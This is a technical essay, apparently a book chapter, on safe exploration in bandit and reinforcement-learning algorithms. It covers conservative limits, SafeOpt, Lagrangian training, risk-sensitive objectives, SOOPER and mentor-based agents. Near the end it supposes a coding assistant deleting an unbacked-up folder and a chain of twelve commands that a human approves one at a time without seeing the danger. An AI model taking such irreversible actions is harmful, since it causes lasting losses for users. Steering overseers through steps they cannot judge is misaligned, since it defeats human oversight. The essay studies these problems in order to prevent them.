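Success can increase the amount of harm permitted. If the system finds a page with an average of 0.6 and shows it to 1,000 people, the budget grows by 150, which is enough to allow 333 consecutive showings of a page that nobody finds useful. The people who see that page don't benefit from the better page shown to earlier visitors.

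Setting a separate limit for every round, as in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), stops a system from building up permission for later losses in this way, but it doesn't necessarily protect each person. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), one action affects a whole network of participants, and the limit applies to their average reward in each round. If the default average is 0.5, an action that gives half the participants a reward of 1 and the other half nothing would meet the limit.

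The limit also depends on how the operator scores harm. The exercise app's strenuous plan has a higher average score than its gentle one despite the injuries, so a conservative bandit with enough data will give the strenuous plan to nearly everyone without breaking the limit.

How many injuries the 10 per cent limit allows depends on where the scale starts. On the original scale, the gentle plan scores 0.5, a full success 1 and an injury −5, so the limit would allow the app to give everyone a plan that injures 9 per cent of users and fully succeeds for the rest. Wu and colleagues' theory needs averages between 0 and 1, so the operator might rescale the scores to make an injury 0 and a full success 1. The gentle plan then scores 0.917, and the limit would allow a plan that injures 17 per cent.

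Finally, the default has to be acceptable. Deb and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper as the policy that a company follows and knows to perform reasonably well, but the company is judging that performance by its own measure. A video app's existing recommender may get plenty of clicks by showing distressing videos to vulnerable people. If a gentler alternative gets 20 per cent fewer clicks, a conservative bandit will count each trial of it as a loss and offset that loss by showing more of the distressing videos.

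## Can every single action be kept within a safety limit?

A stage-wise constraint applies to each action separately, unlike a limit on total losses. The system starts with an action that the operator already considers safe. It allows another action only if a pessimistic estimate of that action's effect meets the limit, and the set of allowed actions grows as the system learns.

These methods can, with high probability, keep the average outcome of every action within the limit. This guarantee requires the operator to know a safe starting action, have a correct model of how outcomes vary across actions, and measure the harm in question. Some newer methods limit the actual outcome rather than just the average, but users may lose much of the benefit as a result.

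### One step with a linear model

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use the same kind of linear model as Kazerouni and colleagues, in which an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The operator knows a baseline action whose average is at least $b_0$, and sets a threshold $b$ somewhat lower. At every round $t$, the chosen action $X_t$ must satisfy

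$$P\big(\langle X_t, \theta^* \rangle \ge b\big) \ge 1 - \delta_t,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights, $\langle X_t, \theta^* \rangle$ is the action's average reward and $\delta_t$ is the accepted chance of error. The gap between $b_0$ and $b$ is an exploration budget for that round only, and the system can't save it for later.

In their simulation, each action consists of two numbers, which could be the amounts of two drugs. A unit of the first drug adds 0.6 to the average reward and a unit of the second adds 0.8, but the algorithm doesn't know this. The baseline treatment is 1.2 units of the first and 1.9 of the second, which gives an average of 2.24. The threshold is 80 per cent of that, or 1.79. At each round, the algorithm, SEGE, takes these steps:

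1. It estimates the two weights from past results and works out which other weights are plausible.
2. It finds the combination of drugs that looks best under its estimate, then calculates that combination's average under the least favourable plausible weights.
3. If this pessimistic average is at least 1.79, and the algorithm has already collected enough varied data, it uses the combination.
4. Otherwise, it explores with a blend of 77.6 per cent of a safe combination and 22.4 per cent of a random one. The safe combination is the baseline until the algorithm finds one whose pessimistic average is at least 2.24.

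The 22.4 per cent figure comes from a worst-case calculation. The operator assumes a maximum size for the weights, which implies that no two allowed combinations differ by more than 2 in average reward. Replacing 22.4 per cent of the baseline therefore lowers the average by at most 0.448, to 1.79. The blend is safe even in the first round, when the algorithm has no data.

SEGE stayed above the threshold in all 250 simulated runs. CLUCB, the conservative algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, fell below it early, which is allowed because its safety limit applies to the total rather than to each action. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, but in the long run it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible rate.

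Khezeli and Bitar have clinical trials in mind, where a doctor can often blend a new treatment with an old one. Many deployed systems can't blend actions this way, such as a chatbot, which can't send 78 per cent of one reply and 22 per cent of another.

### Raising a notification frequency step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the linear formula with the assumption that similar actions have similar average effects. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, takes as input a number $L$, the most that the average outcome can change per unit of difference between two actions. Let $\ell(x)$ be the lower confidence bound for an action $x$, $d(x, x')$ the distance from $x$ to another action $x'$, and $h$ the limit. If $x$ is already in the safe set, SafeOpt adds $x'$ when

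$$\ell(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h.$$

Suppose a health app sends two reminders a day, and its users' average satisfaction must not fall below 6 out of 10. The operator assumes that one more reminder a day changes the average by at most 0.5.

| Reminders a day in the trial | Lower bound on average satisfaction | Further reminders this allows | Highest frequency now in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
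| 2 | 7.5 | (7.5 − 6) / 0.5 = 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.0 | (7.0 − 6) / 0.5 = 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 6.4 | (6.4 − 6) / 0.5 = 0.8 | 7 |

The expansion stops at seven for now. If the true average there is 6.6, more trials will eventually raise the lower bound to 6.5, and the app can then try eight. A doctor could raise a dose in the same way.

SafeOpt considers the safe actions that might be the best and those whose results might show further actions to be safe, then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. A simpler version that always tried the most promising safe action sometimes got stuck, because it never tested mediocre actions at the edge of the safe set.

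Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, with the overall average rating as the safety limit. For one user, it started from a safe film, *Return of the Jedi*, and went on to recommend *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the limit. An algorithm without the constraint recommended a film below the limit, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, within its first four recommendations. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below the limit. The test used only films that each user had chosen to rate, which probably left out many they would have disliked.

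### What the guarantee depends on

The starting action has to be safe. In *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2024), SafeOpt failed to converge when it was given a starting set that broke the limit. Recent work still assumes a safe starting action. For example, the algorithm in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) begins by repeating that action. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) requires only that some safe policy exists, but its method allows breaches while the system looks for one.

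The model of how outcomes vary must also be right. Suppose users tolerate five reminders a day but many are furious at six, so average satisfaction drops from 7 to 4. Because the operator has assumed that satisfaction changes gradually with the number of reminders, the app's results at five would still put seven reminders in the safe set. The operator would first learn of the mistake from the reactions of users who received the extra reminders.

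SafeOpt's confidence bounds also require an assumed limit on how complicated the true relationship between actions and outcomes can be. Each bound is the estimated average plus or minus a multiple, $\beta$, of the estimated uncertainty, and the correct $\beta$ depends on that limit. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that such a limit is very hard to derive in practice. To their knowledge, all implementations had instead used a rule of thumb, such as setting $\beta$ to 2, which invalidates the guarantee.

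They ran SafeOpt with this value 10,000 times on an artificial problem, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit even though the algorithm had a valid value of $L$. Their alternative, LoSBO, relies on $L$ instead of a limit on how complicated the relationship is. The operator still has to know $L$ in advance, because estimating it would take trials that already have to be safe.

Finally, the limit must apply to a measurement of the harm. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where the algorithm chose patterns of electrical stimulation. Bad patterns are often painful, so the researchers required muscle activity to stay above a threshold. But the algorithm was also trying to increase muscle activity, and a pattern that produced strong activity and severe pain would have counted as safe. The reminder app has the same weakness if the people who are most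 annoyed delete it without giving a rating.

### Safe actions that the system never finds

A safe action can be out of reach if every route to it passes through unsafe ones. Suppose the app is choosing when to send a single reminder and starts at 8 am. Users also like reminders at 9 am, dislike them during working hours, and like them best at 8 pm. SafeOpt will expand its safe set through the early morning and stop where satisfaction approaches the limit, so it will never try the evening.

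A better algorithm couldn't fix this with the same information. Given the morning results and the assumed maximum slope, evening reminders might be popular or even worse than midday ones. Sui and colleagues therefore judge SafeOpt only against the best action it can safely reach. They guarantee that, with high probability, every action SafeOpt tries has an average above the limit, and that after enough trials it finds an action almost as good as the best reachable one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) presents a later method with the same goal.

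An operator who already knows that evening reminders are acceptable can add them to the starting set. Otherwise, finding out requires taking a risk. *GoSafe* (2021) presents a robot-learning method that searches for separate safe regions once it can no longer expand the one it knows. It tries settings outside that region, but starts the robot only from conditions it classifies as safe. Fiedler and colleagues mention the use of backup controllers in this kind of work, so that a robot can break off a trial that is going wrong. The app has no equivalent, because a reminder has already interrupted the user by the time the app can detect that it was unwelcome.

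### The average cost and the cost that occurs

Khezeli and Bitar's constraint must hold with high probability, but that probability concerns the system's estimate of the average outcome. Even if the estimate is perfect, the person who receives the action may fare much worse than average. SafeOpt's guarantee has the same limitation.

Suppose the severity of a treatment's side effects is normally distributed across patients, with an average of 0.8, and the limit is 1. A rule that limits only the average allows the treatment, even though about 2 per cent of patients exceed the limit if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 34 per cent do if it is 0.5.

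Ayala-Romero and colleagues found a similar gap in a mobile network. In 5G, a processor must decode incoming signals within about a millisecond or the data may be lost. Ordinary processors use less energy than specialised hardware but are slower. On an experimental 5G platform, a learning system decided every 100 milliseconds how to divide the work between the two. The system had a target for the share of signals processed on time. They found that meeting this target only on average would mean missing it about 35 per cent of the time.

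Their method uses neural networks to learn the whole distribution of possible results and penalises any choice for which the worst 0.5 per cent of results would miss the target. On the test platform, it met the target almost all the time and used 8.5 per cent more power on average than a version based only on averages. But they measured this after training. During training, the method explored by adding random noise to its choices, with no guarantee that the resulting choices would be safe. That is acceptable on a test platform, where a mistake loses some data.

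### A limit on the cost that occurs

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2025) proved regret bounds for versions of the problem in which the constraint must hold with high probability or only in expectation. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) later applied the limit to each patient's actual cost and gave a guarantee for it. Its algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, chooses a dose between zero and a maximum. The paper assumes that benefit and side effects both grow along a known curve $g$, which rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. A higher dose also makes the outcomes more variable.

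Let $c$ be the average cost of a full dose for a patient with given characteristics, $\kappa$ a known bound on the spread of the cost at full dose, $\tau$ the limit, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. A dose $a$ is allowed if

$$g(a)\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2 \ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

For each patient, the algorithm estimates from past results how patients' characteristics affect benefit and side effects. It calculates the largest allowed dose from the highest plausible value of $c$ for this patient. It gives that dose if the highest plausible value of the benefit is positive, and nothing if it is negative.

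The algorithm is therefore cautious about harm but optimistic about benefit. A patient whom the drug can't help may still get the largest allowed dose, as long as the data don't rule out a benefit.

The following table applies the rule to the treatment above, with $\delta$ at 1 per cent. It assumes that benefit and cost are proportional to the dose and that the algorithm has already learned the true average cost.

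| Standard deviation at full dose | Limit on average cost: dose | Patients over the limit | Limit on actual cost: dose | Patients over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.3% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 34% | 43% | 0.1% |

With the larger spread, the stricter rule more than halves the dose and the benefit. Part of this loss comes from using a formula that holds for many kinds of noise. If the operator knew that the noise was normally distributed, they could give 51 per cent of the full dose and still keep breaches to 1 per cent.

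The guarantee allows for two kinds of error. The estimate of the side effects may be wrong, with a small probability that the operator chooses. Even if the estimate is correct, each patient has a probability of up to $\delta$ of exceeding the limit. With $\delta$ at 1 per cent, up to about 100 of 10,000 patients could exceed it. To keep the chance of any of them exceeding it below 1 per cent, leaving aside errors in the estimate, the operator would have to set $\delta$ at one in a million, which would lower the dose in the second row to 29 per cent.

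Dragazis and Pacchiano also proved that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. But they measure regret against the best doses that meet the same limit, so when a patient gets 43 per cent of the full dose and loses 57 per cent of the benefit, none of that loss counts as regret.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the algorithm broke the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 per cent for a method that limited only the expected cost. The experiments used synthetic data and records of ageing batteries, not patient data. In the battery test, electric current was the dose and temperature was the cost. The researchers fitted a linear model to part of the battery data and treated it as the truth, so the algorithm's assumptions held by design.

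In practice, an error in the assumed spread could remove much of the protection. If the operator in the example assumed a standard deviation of 0.1 when the true value was 0.5, the rule would allow 91 per cent of the dose, and about 27 per cent of patients would exceed the limit. The model also does not fit an allergy that even a tiny dose can trigger, because under the model the average cost and its spread both shrink towards zero as the dose does.

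The algorithm doesn't need an operator to supply a safe treatment, because it counts a zero dose as safe and calculates a cautious first dose from the assumed bounds. But a zero dose is safe only in that it avoids side effects, and for someone who is seriously ill, going without treatment may be more dangerous than those side effects.

### What does an expected value promise one user?

Some systems can't blend actions or adjust a dose, but they can choose among actions at random. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) require the random choice for each user to have an expected value at least as high as that of a safe option. The system calculates this value from its current beliefs about each option. At least according to those beliefs, no user does worse on average than with the safe option so that the system can gather information for others.

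In one example, the safe option is worth 0, and the system can also choose among four untried options. It models their values as normally distributed, with means of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1 for each. It may give the next user the first untried option with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the expected value is (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (−1) = 0, which equals the value of the safe option.

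This user has a two-in-three chance of getting an option the system believes is worse than the safe one. If those beliefs are right, the user's overall chance of ending up worse off than with the safe option is about 57 per cent. The promise is that the possible gains balance the possible losses before the draw. Someone who shares the system's beliefs and doesn't mind risk would have no reason to refuse, but someone who couldn't cope with a bad result might.

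Bahar and colleagues call their rule a compromise, because banning options with negative expected values would stop the system from learning about them. They note that the definition ignores variance and suggest replacing the expected value with a risk-aware measure. They also set out to avoid a practice in related work, where a system gets later users to try doubtful options by exploiting information from earlier users that the later ones lack.

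The guarantee requires correct beliefs about the options before anyone has tried them. Each option must also have a single fixed value, so that one trial reveals it completely. A health app doesn't meet this second requirement if its exercise plan helps one user and injures another.

Success can also make the next user's draw riskier. Suppose the first option turns out to be worth 3. To explore the third option, the algorithm gives the next user the first option with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/4, which again has an expected value of 0. The algorithm could have given this user the first option, already known to be worth 3, but the rule compares each draw only with the safe option.

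## What changes when actions have lasting effects?

Bandit methods assume that an action doesn't change the next situation. This assumption fails for an exercise app, because a hard session on Monday leaves the user tired on Tuesday, when a second hard session is more likely to injure them. Each session could pass a safety check on its own even though the week's sessions together injure the user.

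Reinforcement learning can plan for lasting effects, and its usual safety rule limits the total harm expected over a whole sequence of actions. The standard training method aims to meet this limit only by the end of learning. Newer methods can meet it from the first sequence if the system starts with a cautious policy that can take over in time. Where nobody can undo a mistake, the system also needs to learn from something other than its own trials, such as a person it can ask.

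### A limit on the cost of a whole sequence

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost at each step. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

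where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost and $d$ the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

In the exercise app, the state could be the user's fitness and tiredness, and the action could be today's session. The reward could be the fitness gained, and the cost could be 1 for a day of pain and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the discount, a limit of 2 means users have at most two painful days per programme on average. The designer has to decide how many painful days are acceptable, but not how much fitness a painful day is worth.

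If the operator knows the transition probabilities and there are few states, they can find the best policy directly with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the method solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The operator of a deployed system rarely knows the transition probabilities, so the system has to learn a policy from experience.

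### Two updates of Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training turns the limit into a price. It subtracts a penalty weight $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and trains the policy to maximise what is left. After each round it adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the current policy and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

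Suppose the exercise app can choose among three programmes, the limit is two painful days, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.

| Programme | Expected fitness gain | Expected painful days | Gain minus penalty, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 16 | 1 | 16 | 14.5 | 15 |
| Hard | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 15 |

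In the first round there is no penalty, so the app chooses the hard programme. It causes five painful days, three more than the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In the second round the mixed programme has the highest score. It causes one painful day, one fewer than the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

The hard and mixed programmes now tie. The best policy within the limit assigns the hard programme with probability 1/4 and the mixed one with probability 3/4, which gives an average of exactly two painful days and a fitness gain of 17. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to choose at random like this. A quarter of users can then expect five painful days each, which is within the limit because the other three-quarters can expect only one.

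Training may also oscillate around the solution. If the app breaks the tie in favour of the hard programme, $\lambda$ jumps to 2.5, and the app uses the mixed programme for three rounds until $\lambda$ is back at 1. The average over these four rounds is two painful days, but one round in four is well over the limit.

Early rounds can break the limit because the penalty rises only after the painful days have occurred. With 1,000 users in the first round, the app causes about 5,000 painful days instead of the permitted 2,000. Starting with a large $\lambda$ helps only to a limited extent, because a real learner has no data on how many painful days the hard programme causes until some users have had them.

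A system can also stay within the limit despite a single disastrous moment. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected total spreads the danger at one point over the whole sequence. For example, a car that stays 50 metres from other traffic at 99 readings and crashes at the hundredth has an average distance of 49.5 metres.

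They replace the cost limit with the chance of never leaving a set of safe states. If a system stays safe at each step with probability 0.99, it has only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 100 steps. An emergency controller tries to make this long-run survival rate as high as possible, even if the regular controller behaves as badly as it can, while the regular controller minimises the ordinary running cost. They prove that learning converges, but the learner still has to discover from experience which actions lead out of the safe states.

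### Constrained Policy Optimization and its successors

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization in 2017 to keep cost within a limit at every policy update. The method allows only small changes, because data from the old policy are little help in predicting how a very different one would perform. It estimates how these changes would affect reward and cost, picks the best one that appears to meet the limit, and shrinks the step if necessary. The estimates come from samples, so the policy can still exceed the limit in practice.

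Later methods are mostly simpler. Lin and colleagues describe a penalised version of Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that clips large policy changes instead of solving a separate problem at each step. Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, or CRPO, uses no penalty weight. It improves the reward while the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it exceeds the limit, so it also reacts after a breach has happened.

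Researchers needed common tests for such methods, and in 2019 Alex Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. Lin and colleagues use its successor, Safety Gymnasium, though some researchers still use the original tasks. In both, harm occurs when the robot touches a simulated obstacle, and an experimenter can repeat that contact thousands of times.

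### Risk over a whole sequence

A designer can also apply a risk-averse objective to the total reward of a sequence, $R$. One choice is exponential utility, which Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the system risk-averse. When $\beta$ is close to 0, $V$ is roughly the average of $R$ plus $\beta/2$ times the variance of $R$. As $\beta$ becomes more negative, $V$ depends mostly on the lowest totals.

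For example, suppose one programme always gives a total of 5, and another gives 7 to nine users in ten and 0 to the rest. The second has the higher average, 6.3. With $\beta = -0.1$ its value is 6.03, so a mildly cautious system still chooses it. With $\beta = -1$ its value falls to 2.29, and the system chooses the first.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can also apply to whole sequences, but then the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best midway. Suppose one user in ten has an old injury flare up in the first week. The other nine always score 10. For the injured user, the app can prescribe rest, which always scores 2, or demanding exercises, which score 4 in 80% of cases and −2 in the rest.

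Before the programme starts, the worst 10 per cent of cases are exactly the flare-ups. These cases average 2.8 with demanding exercises and 2 with rest, so the plan with the best CVaR includes the exercises. Once a user has a flare-up, the worst 10 per cent of that user's possible outcomes is −2 with the exercises and 2 with rest, so rest now has the better CVaR.

The initial plan was cautious before a flare-up but not after one, because every flare-up already counted among the worst cases. After a flare-up, an operator has to choose between keeping to the plan, which is better for the worst-off tenth as a group, and planning again, which is better for an injured user who wants to avoid further harm.

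Exponential utility doesn't have this problem. The scores of the nine unaffected users add the same term to the expectation whichever treatment the injured user gets, so the two treatments rank the same before and after the flare-up. The system can therefore work backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages the values of the possible next states, while Fei and colleagues' equations average exponentials of those values and then take a logarithm.

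This objective can require an enormous amount of data. Fei and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm's regret after $T$ steps is at least of the order of

$$\frac{e^{|\beta| H/2} - 1}{|\beta|}\,\sqrt{T \log T},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in each sequence and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The table gives the first factor.

| Steps per sequence | $\beta$ close to 0 | $\beta = -0.1$ | $\beta = -1$ |
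|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 147 |
| 20 | 10 | 17 | 22,000 |
| 40 | 20 | 64 | 485 million |

The number of sequences needed to reach a given average regret grows with the square of this factor. With $\beta = -1$, going from 10 steps to 20 therefore requires more than 20,000 times as much data.

Very rare disasters explain much of this growth. If a 10-step programme otherwise always gives a total of 10, a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 0 instead lowers its value by about 0.7 when $\beta = -1$. With 20 steps and a total of 20, a chance of 1 in 485 million has the same effect. A learner this sensitive to rare disasters can't establish that a plan is good until it has enough data to rule them out.

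Fei and colleagues propose algorithms that collect this data by optimistic exploration, which gives unfamiliar actions a bonus. The bonus is larger for a more risk-averse system because more of its objective depends on what it hasn't yet learned. As with the mean-variance rule for bandits, a more cautious objective leads to more trials of unfamiliar actions.

### A cautious policy that takes over

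Safety during learning requires a different kind of method. García and Fernández returned control to a baseline policy whenever their system reached an unfamiliar situation. They tested this on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and managing a simulated business. However, this rule can intervene in harmless situations and miss familiar ones that are harmful.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, base the decision on predicted cost instead. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy, a cautious but not very good policy that the operator has before learning begins. It could come from a simulator or past records. SOOPER also learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, using several neural networks and measuring its uncertainty by how much they disagree.

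At each step, the new policy proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. SOOPER lets it act only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the prior policy from then on. It includes an extra charge for every step about which the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches the limit, the prior policy acts instead.

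Suppose the limit is 2, and ignore the discount.

| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost of the new action, then the prior policy | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | New policy |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | New policy |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | Prior policy |

The check at step 2 already included the cost of handing over to the prior policy, so that policy should still be able to finish within the limit when it takes over at step 3.

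Between runs in the real world, SOOPER improves the new policy inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The new policy can do better only by finding a route that is more rewarding and whose cost stays low enough not to trigger the takeover. A bonus for uncertain parts of the model leads it to collect data there, which makes later cost estimates less pessimistic and allows more actions.

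Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode (a run from start to reset). They also proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees first explored without regard to reward, so good performance was guaranteed only at the end.

The proofs assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the world responds smoothly to actions, and that the operator knows bounds on how fast and how complex the variation in that response can be. They also assume that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The prior policy must meet the limit in every version of the world that the operator considers plausible, and its cost from any state must be no higher than the best policy's.

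This last requirement is hard to meet in a deployed system because the fallback has to work in the situations that exploration creates, as well as those where the user started. A physiotherapist's gentle programme is probably a safe fallback for a healthy user, but it may be too much for someone whose knee the app has just injured.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated control tasks, including some from Safety Gym. They trained each prior policy in a version of the task with altered physics, then let the algorithms continue in the true version. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, a standard penalty-weight method, and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also hands over to a backup policy. All of them started from the same prior policy.

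SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also performed at least as well as every other algorithm that stayed within the limit. It remained safe in a test where its only input was small greyscale images, and in another where its prior policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

The most persuasive test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its sensors and controls. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy from the simulator and stayed within the limit throughout. It also stayed within the limit with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

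Wendl and colleagues also tested the parts separately. When they let simulated runs continue after the prior policy took over, the system kept incurring high costs because it did not learn to avoid situations that required a takeover. On a task with a target half the usual size, versions that learned a new policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. Starting from the prior policy worked, and SOOPER learned faster than a version whose only fallback was to brake. A good prior policy therefore helps the system learn as well as stay safe.

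These results are strong for robots but leave two gaps for systems that deal with people. The limit applies to the expected cost, which the experiments generally estimated by averaging 128 runs, so a single run could go well over the limit. The method also relies on resets. An experimenter can put a car back at the start after each run but can't undo the effects of a bad month on a user. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

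### When there is no way back

A fallback policy helps little once the damage is permanent, such as after a coding assistant has deleted a folder that had no backup. Similarly, a language-model agent may be unable to withdraw a form it has submitted on a live website.

One response is to allow a system only those actions that will probably let it return to its current state. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed this rule in 2012, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) cite it in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Under this rule, the coding assistant could edit a file with a saved history but not delete the folder.

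This rule requires the system to know enough about its surroundings to judge whether it can return before it acts. It also excludes useful actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or performing surgery. Even returning to the same state may not undo the harm. If the assistant breaks a web page and then restores it, the business still loses the orders customers would have placed in the meantime.

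Without some such knowledge, the problem has no solution. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, so a system that knows nothing else can only guess.

Most theory avoids the problem of lasting effects by assuming that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, or that someone periodically resets the system. Some work instead judges a system only by how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, a system performs perfectly after a bad action that makes all its later choices irrelevant, because no other choices would do better.

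### Why a thorough explorer meets disaster

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this lenient standard leads to disaster if a system has to meet it in every environment that a computer program could describe. They call a system asymptotically optimal if its performance in each of these environments eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. The environments may change over time and have no resets.

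Their proof starts by showing that such a system must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some action a thousand times with poor results and will never try it again. Its experience can't rule out a world that has behaved identically so far, but in which the next attempt would bring the highest reward forever. In that world the system would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

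If a course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time, the chance of avoiding the disaster is at most 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it falls to zero over an unlimited number. The only alternative is that the disaster becomes impossible to cause, which for a system acting in the real world would probably mean a great loss of ability. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the system ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

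The theorem's only assumption about the real environment is that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. It applies to any event, not only the system's own destruction, so if serious injury to a user remains possible, a sufficiently thorough explorer will eventually cause it.

This strong result applies to a very demanding goal, finding the best policy in every describable world. No operator needs a system that meets this goal, and a system that gives it up can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment, which may never come, and 1 from then on. A system that weighs these possibilities sensibly tries the second action at the start. If that action still gives 0 at step 100, the system estimates a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give 1, and never tries it again.

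Safe exploration requires accepting that the system may miss some very good outcomes. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He never tried it, so he could never find out.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action it believes is best. At other times it hands control to the mentor and watches, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a small simulated world with traps, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

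The guarantee holds only if the mentor won't cause the disaster and the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and how the mentor actually acts. It also compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so it doesn't rule out an early mistake by the agent. The ideal version weighs every environment that a program could describe, so any practical version has to approximate it.

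A human who only vetoes dangerous proposals would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer that arrangement when the human can recognise the danger. They doubt that the human always can. A person may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complicated for them to think of, and may not see the danger when a machine proposes it. For example, a programmer might never think of a particular chain of twelve commands, yet approve each one when the assistant asks.

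### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. This is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An average risk of 1 in 1,000 per round looks small, but over 1,000 rounds it makes a catastrophe more likely than not. The paper therefore requires the agent's total extra risk, compared with that of the mentor it can ask for help, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

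They first show that, in general, a system that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One such family might be rules of the form "recommend rest if the pain score is above some threshold", as long as an adversary can't choose each user's exact score.

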